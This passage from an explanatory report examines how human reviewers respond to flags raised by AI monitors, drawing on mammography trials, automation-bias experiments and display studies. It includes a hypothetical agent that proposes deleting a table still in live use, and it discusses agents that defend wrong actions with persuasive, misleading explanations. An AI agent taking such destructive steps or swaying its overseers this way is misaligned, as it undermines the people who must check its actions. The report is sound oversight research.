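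Finding a cancer early can save a life even if it would not have become apparent for three years, so the extra detections may still be beneficial. Some may be overdiagnosis, but two years of follow-up can't show which ones. The AI group had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, but the researchers report those counts only descriptively.

MASAI tested radiologists and AI working together, so its main results do not show how often radiologists overruled the AI or whether they were right to. The trial supports using an AI's score to allocate radiologists' time. As Gommers told ecancer, it does not support screening without radiologists, because at least one of them read every mammogram.

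### What the AI decides alone

None of the four designs lets the AI recall a woman without a radiologist's agreement. They differ more in what happens when the AI finds nothing suspicious.

| Design | If the AI flags the case | If the AI does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the second reader | A panel decides, or the woman is recalled if the first reader agrees | The first reader's "normal" is final |
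| Third reader | A panel decides | The two radiologists carry on as before |
| Alert after a "normal" reading | The same radiologist looks again | The radiologist's reading stands, and a second radiologist still reads the case |
| Sets the number of readers | Two radiologists read | One radiologist reads |

When the AI replaces one reader or decides how many readers a mammogram gets, the mammograms it doesn't flag get no second human opinion. Almost all the saving in labour comes from this, because most mammograms are normal. Using the AI as a third reader replaces nobody and adds work. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the conference had 61 percent more cases to discuss. The choice therefore depends partly on whether a programme is short of radiologists or mainly wants to find more cancers. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10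 percent* reports that a Glasgow study of 17 possible arrangements favoured having the AI replace one reader and also serve as an extra safeguard.

A programme could go further and let the AI pass mammograms on its own. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 57 percent of examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 percent lower. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group despite the normal tag. The calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

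Letting the AI recall women on its own would make its flag a blocking one. Warren and colleagues mention the possibility of sending cases straight to recall when the AI is very confident, which would prevent humans from overruling those flags. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* simulates direct recall but calls it ethically and legally impermissible in practice without a radiologist. The potential harm is a weaker objection here than for many AI agents' actions, because a needless recall leads to more tests rather than immediate treatment. But false flags are so common that somebody has to filter them. In the AI arm of the London study, recalling every woman flagged by either reader would have included almost 12 percent of the healthy women.

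EDITH, a British trial registered with ISRCTN as *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), is planned to include 660,000 women. It compares double reading with two AI designs, one in which AI replaces the second reader and one in which AI sets the number of readers. In the second design, a very high AI score always sends the case to arbitration, even if the radiologists who read it saw nothing wrong. But in every arm, at least two people make the final decision about cancer. The researchers will record how often cases go to arbitration and follow the women for more than three years to count interval cancers.

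## How a flag changes the judgement of the person who sees it

The earlier cost calculations assumed that a reviewer upholds a fixed share of true flags and a fixed share of false ones. In practice these shares vary, because working with a monitor changes how carefully reviewers look and what they expect to find. People in some experiments made easily avoidable mistakes because they followed a machine, while people in others ignored a machine that was right.

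### Acting on flags and relying on silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways of responding to a warning system. *Compliance* is doing what a warning calls for, as when a developer stops the deletion of `customers_copy` because of a flag. *Reliance* is taking no precautions while there is no warning, as when a developer lets the agent run unwatched because no flag has appeared.

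How far a person should comply with a flag depends on the PPV, and how far they should rely on the absence of one depends on the *negative predictive value* (NPV), which is the share of unflagged cases that are harmless. In theory, false alarms should make people less willing to act on a flag because they lower the PPV, and misses should make people less willing to relax without one because they lower the NPV.

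When harm is rare, a monitor's PPV is far lower than its NPV. The monitor in the earlier worked example had a PPV of about 15 percent. Of the 9,882 actions it did not flag, two were harmful, so its NPV was 99.98 percent. A developer who works with this monitor for a few months will see mostly false flags and may never learn of a miss. That gives the developer reason to doubt the flags and to stop checking actions the monitor does not flag.

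*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the theory on 32 students, who had to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm. The others had an alarm that was always right, one that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, or one that missed 32 failures in 80 trials. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

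| Alarm | Acted on true alarms | Acted on false alarms | Did nothing when it was rightly silent | Did nothing when it missed a failure | Time to respond to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 96% | – | 93% | – | 0.41 s |
| False alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | – | 1.69 s |
| Misses | 100% | – | 82% | 5% | 0.37 s |

As the theory predicts, students whose alarm missed failures trusted it completely when it sounded but kept checking the gauge when it was silent, so they did worse with the joystick. False alarms did more damage than the theory predicts. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true one, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also did worse with the joystick while the alarm was silent, even though this alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than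 misses and may come to distrust the whole system.

Both faulty alarms were wrong in 32 of 80 trials, but only the one that gave false alarms left students significantly worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm. That alarm had a PPV of 56 percent, but half the trials contained a failure, so it gave the students almost no new information. If only one action in 500 were harmful, a flag with the same PPV would be very informative, and a reviewer who treated it as noise would be making a serious mistake.

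### Automation bias in simulated flight

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a person to follow a wrong instruction (an *error of commission*) or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it (an *error of omission*).

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999 and described in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that told them when to act. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that they could check it against their gauges, which were always right.

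Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA on the same research, gives the detailed figures. The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to mention six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The table shows the average student's results.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the aid was silent (6 events) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
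| Wrong instructions followed (6 events) | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses overall (100 events) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not mention, while students without it missed 3 percent. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none. They did not look at the gauges often enough, even though on average they thought the aid was about 82 percent reliable when it was 94 percent reliable, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors.

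Despite these errors, the students did better overall with the aid. When it was right, they responded correctly 94 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for students without it. When it failed, they responded correctly only 47 percent of the time, while students without it were almost always right. If people kept responding this way, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five. This estimate treats all events as equally important. An aid that helped with routine events but led people to miss the dangerous ones could do harm at a much lower failure rate.

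Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the aircraft's warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People who say they would always check a monitor's flag may therefore not do so in practice.

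Skitka told Aviation Today that people tend to take mental shortcuts. The article also mentions that people put in less effort when they share a task, and that they may treat a computer as an authority. All three tendencies could apply to a developer approving an agent's commands.

### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

The main radiology experiment found an even larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they were told came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

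| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so experience mattered only when the suggestions were wrong. In those cases, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

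The AI was simulated, and its ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The experiment compared correct advice with wrong advice but not with no advice, so it cannot show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have judged correctly on their own. Other studies have found smaller effects. In one from Milan, mentioned in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

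In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) compared radiologists' readings with and without the marks of a real AI program. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. Each read every scan both ways, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had a false mark. The three inexperienced readers were sure that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked place in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For the moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, which could have been due to chance. For the very experienced readers, it stayed at 19.

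The false marks led the inexperienced readers to recommend follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of 9. But the program also helped these readers most, raising the share of aneurysms they found from 69 percent to 100 percent. An organisation that hid flags from its junior reviewers to protect them from automation bias would also lose this benefit.

Experience made a similar difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026). Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented case reports, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. When the estimate was badly wrong, early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 45 percent of cases, down from 77 percent, while advanced residents stayed at about 90 percent. The advanced residents evidently noticed a problem,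 since they rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the early-stage residents. The reports described the findings in words, which may have made a contradiction easier to spot than it would be on an image.

### Why silence is harder to resist than a false flag

Experience seems to protect people less well when the AI misses something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a British study, published in July 2026, in which ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years. Their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent on cancers the AI had failed to mark. Their specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent on healthy women whose images the AI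 had wrongly marked, so they did not follow its false flags.

Both changes would also have occurred if the readers had, for any reason, become less willing to recall women in the second round. The study cannot rule this out, because all of them read without AI first. Eye tracking gives some support to automation bias, as the readers looked less closely at the cancers the AI had missed, but the differences were small (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47).

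In simulated flights, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow an automated aid's wrong instructions (errors of commission) but no less likely to miss what the aid missed (errors of omission). Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

One likely reason is that a false flag points to something a person can check. A radiologist can examine the marked area, and a developer can open the flagged table. To find a miss, they would have to search the whole image or read every command, which is the work the monitor was supposed to save them. Telling reviewers to be careful with flags may therefore help them handle flags without helping them find what the monitor missed.

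### When people ignore a flag

People can also give a machine too little weight. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* calls this *algorithmic aversion*. With alarms, it usually happens because many earlier ones were false. People then respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect* or alarm fatigue.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people, who did a quality control task with the help of an alarm while also working on other tasks. The alarm's PPV, the share of its alarms that were correct, ranged from 10 to 90 percent. When participants had no way of checking an alarm and its PPV was 50 percent or less, most of them ignored many alarms.

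Participants in such experiments tend to use one of two strategies. Some respond to all alarms or to none, depending on whether they consider the alarm good enough. Others use *probability matching*, which means the share of alarms they respond to is about the share they believe are true. If they think 80 percent of the alarms are true, they respond to about 80 percent of them.

Probability matching makes little sense for a reviewer who cannot tell true alarms from false ones, even though it feels like a fair compromise. In the earlier example, 18 of the 118 flags are true, and a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and a missed harm as a loss of 50. A reviewer who upheld 15 percent of the flags at random would stop about three of the harmful actions and release 15, for a total loss of about 780. Blocking all the flagged actions would give a loss of 100, and letting them all run would give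 a loss of 900.

Ignoring a flag can be the right decision if the reviewer has no way to check it and the probability that it is correct is too low to justify acting on it. An organisation therefore learns little from the share of flags that reviewers overrule unless it also knows how many of those flags were correct and how much harm the mistakes caused.

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the underlying data, even though checking took time from another task. A warning about complacency is unlikely to have nearly as large an effect. The benefit remained when checking took more work, but adding another task affected it. This suggests that giving a developer a way to open the flagged table is worthwhile even if it takes some effort to use, but it may not help much if the developer is supervising several other agents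 at the same time.

People can fail to benefit from good advice for reasons other than a low PPV. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors reasoned their way to a diagnosis in written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors gained almost nothing from a model that was much better at the task than they were. The scores alone can't show whether the doctors rejected its correct suggestions or didn't ask it the right questions.

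### Are people and AI better together?

A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction when it considered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The average was therefore already uncertain for the newest systems of the time, which are now old.

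The review found that combining people with an AI usually beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People also tended to lose accuracy on decisions but gain on creative work. Reviewing a flag is a decision, so these results favour using a human reviewer mainly where the reviewer is better than the monitor at the task.

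Later evidence looks more favourable partly because it compares people using AI with people working alone, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues compared people using AI with whichever of the two did better alone, the person or the AI. Sánchez concludes that AI helps doctors with well-defined detection tasks. In a trial with 685 patients, for example, doctors using AI during colonoscopy found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 percent of patients, compared with 40.4 percent without it. But people can improve a lot with AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people were right 55 percent of the time before talking to a language model and 71 percent afterwards, while the model was right 75 percent of the time when asked directly.

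Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs. Sánchez reports a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely. They found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. The study compared two periods without a randomised control group, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, reviewers will become worse at catching a monitor's misses the longer they work with it.

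### Confirmation bias when the AI knows more

Recchia and colleagues argue that *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, makes it hard for people to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. In their larger experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban. They first read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web for evidence.

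They were right 73 to 74 percent of the time, and would have been right 75 percent of the time had they accepted every answer from GPT-4. Ten people who searched without seeing an AI's answer did equally well, at 73 percent. Two of those ten scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen one. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held anyone back, but the experiment gives no sign that the answers helped.

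More worryingly, people were more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their research than before it. Their confidence rose less than it did for correct answers, so the research had some value. But confidence in wrong answers rose even in a group that received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true claims, so confirming them does not show that its conclusion is right.

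The same could happen with `customers_copy`. Suppose the agent explains that the table is a leftover because its name ends in "copy", somebody created it last year and the project has newer tables. The developer could verify all three statements and become more confident, even though all three could be true of a table that a live service still uses. A persuasive flag can mislead a reviewer in the same way.

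The participants were not experts in most of the subjects, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder for a person to detect, so the problem could persist or get worse. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people using a language model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. The people may have succeeded largely by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. This works as long as people know things the model does not. A developer who knows what the instruction meant still has knowledge the model lacks, even if the model is better at almost everything else.

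### What leads to too much trust and what to too little

The studies contradict each other less than they seem to. In most of them, people go wrong because they do not or cannot check, and so act on what they expect of the machine. They follow a false flag if earlier flags were usually right, and ignore a true one if earlier flags were usually wrong. If the machine has seldom been caught missing anything, they stop looking when it raises no flag. A reviewer can therefore trust the same monitor too little when it raises a flag and too much when it does not.

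People are more likely to follow a flag when the task is hard or they lack expertise, because they have no firm opinion of their own to set against the machine's. Expertise helps most when the machine points to something an expert can judge, but the pilots had the knowledge to recognise a false fire warning and did not use it. A heavy workload probably makes people follow more false flags and ignore more true ones. Manzey and colleagues predicted that busy people would check fewer alarms, and would instead follow more of those with a high PPV and ignore more of those with a low one.

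Whether people see the AI's flag before or after the original images may also matter. The radiologists in the aneurysm study had to look at the AI's marks first, and the inexperienced ones often accepted false marks. The London arbitration panels looked at the mammograms first and overruled roughly three in four of the AI's correct flags on difficult cancers. But the tasks, programs and readers differed, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the contrast was due to the order.

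People also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up a positive AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Another said referring doctors became uneasy when they heard of such a finding, so radiologists had to justify disagreeing with it. A reviewer in that position may uphold a flag without believing it, and more training in judging flags won't change that.

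An organisation that wants to know how its own reviewers behave has to test their compliance and reliance separately. To test compliance, it can give them a mixture of true and false flags and record how many of each they uphold. To test reliance, it can plant harmful test actions that carry no flag, then compare how many are caught by reviewers with the monitor and by reviewers without it. The second test is easy to leave out, but it is needed because reviewers who handle every flag perfectly can still miss everything the monitor misses.

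## How disagreement should be shown

The way an organisation displays flags partly determines how far reviewers follow them and how much they relax when no flag appears. The organisation chooses when a flag appears, whether the screen identifies its source, what information comes with it and whether the agent can reply. Researchers have tested all four choices, but mostly one at a time and rarely on people who supervise AI agents.

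### Judging before or after seeing the flag

An organisation can ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar measures on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was wrong a quarter of the time, made suggestions and explained them. Two designs showed the suggestion at once. The other three were *cognitive forcing* designs, meant to make people think before they accept an answer. One made participants answer before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click a button to see it.

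| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced the damage from wrong suggestions by nearly half, and people did no worse overall. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a delay. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an organisation that lets reviewers choose the display they prefer may end up with a worse one.

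Official procedures often show the machine's answer first. In Catalonia, the RisCanvi program estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend, and an official then confirms or changes the estimate. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. In two experiments modelled on this procedure, volunteers judged defendants' guilt from witness statements with the help of a fictitious AI. When the AI contradicted the evidence, they were less accurate, particularly if they saw its assessment before giving their own.

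Seeing the AI's answer first may do no harm when the AI is better than the human at the task. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and the others 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was unlikely to lower a doctor's score.

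The trial also revealed a problem with asking the person first. Doctors in the second group pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but Everett and colleagues saw signs that the doctors' answers influenced it. A monitor should therefore finish its assessment before it receives the reviewer's.

Reviewers can take longer when they judge a case before seeing the AI's flag. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pools studies of radiologists looking for lung nodules on CT scans. Reading took about 78 seconds longer per scan when the AI's marks appeared after the radiologist's own reading, and 11 seconds less when they appeared from the start, though neither change was statistically significant.

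Faster reading may be less careful. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI and, at least six weeks later, read them again with an AI's scores and marks beside the images. Half the women had cancer.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 21 s |
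| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 13 s |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | – |

The radiologists moved towards the AI's balance of misses and false alarms. The two readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to normal and only six the other way, so the AI affected them mainly when it found nothing suspicious. Accepting a risk of more misses for fewer false alarms might be reasonable in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but an organisation that shows scores from the start should expect the monitor's threshold to influence its reviewers' thresholds.

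If an organisation sends a developer only flagged commands, the approval prompt reveals the flag. In the German screening study, radiologists read the mammograms anyway, so an alert after a "normal" reading could come as a surprise. For a flagged command, the display can still withhold the monitor's reasons until the developer has given a first opinion.

### Identifying the source

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if a second reader knows whether an AI or a human made the first reading. Four radiologists each reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, with boxes around the areas that the first reader had found suspicious. The researchers randomly assigned each case to an AI or a human first reader and, separately, disclosed or concealed which it was. The boxes looked the same either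 way, and the second reader made the final decision.

The odds that a second reader corrected a mistake were about twice as high when the mistake was an AI's as when it was a human's. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise, so this does not prove that the readers were more suspicious of it. Most of the corrections concerned false alarms. The readers removed 63 percent of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21 percent of those on benign masses.

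Second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1 percent of cases when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a human, and in 13.6 percent when they did not. These appear to be percentages of all cases, including those where the first reader was right, because second readers corrected 48 percent of the wrong first readings (213 of 446). The results do not separate AI from human first readers, so we can't tell whether disclosure made second readers more critical of AI in particular.

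The second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks by the AI but none by a human. They knew the mark came from the AI in only seven of those cases, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to be the main reason. Most of the 13 cancers were small or hard to see.

Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8 percent, compared with 85.0 percent), because the AI raised more false alarms. The study had only four second readers, and 39 percent of the women had cancer, which may have made the readers unusually alert. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the program. This is modest evidence for disclosure, but labeling the source takes almost no effort and also lets reviewers consider what information the source could not have had.

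### What to show with the flag

Approval prompts for AI agents often show too little for anyone to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them an uninformative prompt was part of the problem. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

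*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much more a prompt should show. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, which looks harmless, but it built that file from the raw invoices several steps earlier. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to decide on 12 such requests, half of which were unsafe.

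| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last screen added only a statement connecting those facts, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This may have helped further, but after adjustment the 95 percent interval for its effect ran from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. It did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

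The fuller screens also made people refuse more harmless requests. In the earlier worked example, 18 of 118 flagged actions were harmful. If the rates in this experiment applied to those actions, replacing the short description with the fullest screen would stop between five and six more harmful actions and about six more harmless ones. That would be well worth it if missing a harmful action is 50 times as bad as stopping a harmless one.

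Marking a location without stating a conclusion can mislead people. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed X-rays of arms and hands to 94 radiographers and students. Participants first saw the plain image, then a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced an AI, and finally the AI's verdict with a confidence percentage. On images with a fracture or other abnormality, participants' accuracy fell from 65.9 to 57.6 percent after the heatmap and rose to 72.4 percent after the verdict.

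This does not establish that a verdict is better than a heatmap. Everyone saw the two in the same order, so part of the final rise could come from looking again, and many participants used their phones. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. When it was wrong, participants' accuracy fell from 62.3 percent at the start to 57.5 percent at the end, and students' accuracy fell from 59.0 to 49.4 percent. In one case the AI was 99.3 percent confident in a wrong diagnosis. Showing a confidence score may therefore reduce accuracy further unless the organisation has checked that the score is calibrated.

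Reasons can persuade people even when the reasons are bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people received help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, both correct and incorrect, and did not improve their joint results with the AI.

An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests showing people an AI's evidence without its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check AI-written sentences for factual errors with the help of an AI assistant that searched the web. They tested nine versions of the assistant's output against no help, focusing on 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. When the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, people who saw only search results and quotations from sources were right 79.3 percent of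 the time, compared with 71.3 percent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0 and 61.5 percent).

When people were also shown the assistant's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86 percent if the verdict was correct, but was significantly lower than that of people without help if it was wrong. Adding fairly well-calibrated confidence scores did not prevent this. A likely reason is that people can check a quotation themselves, while a verdict is an easy answer to accept.

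The best display also changed with practice. In a later round with more experienced raters, the quotations no longer helped, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than they were with no assistance. An organisation that tests a display on new reviewers should test it again after they have used it for a while.

### Showing an argument for the other side

If an explanation acts as an argument for its conclusion, a display can add an argument against it. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Everyone saw the same model's predictions, which were wrong for 8 of the 20 reviews. People who also saw a second model's opposing prediction, with its supporting words highlighted, followed fewer of the wrong predictions than those who saw only the first model's explanation.

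When Reingold and colleagues showed people two models that disagreed about whether a review was genuine or fake, people followed fewer wrong predictions, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction meant choosing the right one, so people probably also followed somewhat fewer correct predictions. Highlighting the evidence for both answers from a single model worked less well than showing two models that disagreed. Unlike Bansal and colleagues, Reingold and colleagues did not find that a single explanation made people agree more with wrong predictions, so the effect of explanations seems to depend on the task.

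*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found a similar trade-off with second opinions from other people. Any second opinion, even one that agreed with the AI, made people rely on the AI less when it was wrong. But second opinions that wrongly disagreed with the AI also led people to reject good advice. Jain and colleagues also tried showing people two complete AI arguments side by side, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This prevented overreliance, but people did no better than they did without help, even on sentences the assistant had judged correctly.

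A second opinion is therefore useful mainly where reviewers follow the monitor too readily. It could do harm where reviewers already dismiss most of the monitor's correct flags, as the London arbitration panels did with difficult cancers.

### Letting the agent reply

A flag is an argument against the agent's action, and the agent can often defend the action. The agent may have read files that the monitor never received, and it may be better at writing a convincing explanation than the monitor is at writing a warning.

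*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people judge better after hearing both sides. The experiments covered 507 human judgements about little-known developments in science and technology. People chose between a true and a false statement, then read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. When two copies of the model argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single copy argued for one of the statements and people could question it, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 percent). Starting accuracy was low because the researchers included roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect beliefs about each topic.

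A reviewer who sees only the monitor's reasons, or only the agent's, is in a similar position to the people who heard one side. Their position was worse than most reviewers' is, because the single model argued for the false statement as often as the true one. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from showing both sides, perhaps because their raters could search the web and so needed the arguments less.

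Carro and colleagues made the contest as equal as they could by giving both sides the same model and three turns of at most 100 words. Both sides also wrote at the same time, because earlier research had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. The results therefore do not show what happens when a fluent agent answers a terse monitor and has the last word.

There is some evidence that the wrong side can be more persuasive, but it comes from panels of AI judges, and people may behave differently. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time.

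An organisation can reduce the advantage of fluency by asking the agent for something the reviewer can check. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) argues that an agent should state, for each important choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. A reviewer can't test "I deleted it because it was test data", but "I would have kept it if any program used it" can turn out to be false, or to be true and count against the deletion. Lumbroso also wants agents to list what they did not verify. Nobody has tested these proposals in an experiment on reviewers, but they address the problem of an agent that supports a wrong conclusion with many true but irrelevant details.

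The agent's reply should go to the reviewer, not the monitor, because it could lead the monitor to withdraw a correct flag. The agent should also write the reply without seeing the monitor's reasons, so that neither can rebut the other.

### A display for deleting `customers_copy`

The table below shows a possible display for the developer who asked an agent to "clean up the test data". The details and figures are invented. The first four parts appear immediately, and the rest appear after the developer answers the question.

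| Part | Text on the screen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Request and action | You asked the agent to "clean up the test data". It proposes to delete the table `customers_copy`. | Experiment: part of the fuller screens tested by Hossain and colleagues |
| Consequence | The deletion is permanent. The latest backup is from Sunday, and any later changes would be lost. | Experiment, with an uncertain result (Hossain and colleagues) |
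| Evidence | 12,400 rows, created last March. The program `billing_export` read the table yesterday. Link: open the table. | Experiment on fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) |
| First opinion | Did you mean to include this table? Yes, no or not sure. | Experiments on other tasks (Buçinca and colleagues; Agudo and colleagues) |
| Flag and its source | An AI monitor flagged this command because your request does not name the table and the deletion is permanent. | Source: one small experiment (Sossavi and colleagues). Giving a reason: judgement |
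| What the monitor could not see | It received your messages and the command, but not the table's contents or the agent's searches. | Judgement |
| Past accuracy | We investigated 40 randomly chosen flags on table deletions. Six were correct. | Judgement, with indirect support from experiments on alarms |
| Agent's reply | I classed this as test data because no file in the project mentions it. I would have kept it if any program used it. I did not check programs outside the project. | Hearing both sides: experiments with mixed results. Form of the reply: judgement |
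| Choices | Keep the table; ask its owner; back it up and then delete it; delete it now. | Judgement |

An ordinary program queries the database for the evidence, so the developer does not have to rely on the agent's or monitor's account of it, or decide which AI is more trustworthy. Here the evidence resolves most of the disagreement, because the agent would have kept the table if a program used it, and `billing_export` read it yesterday.

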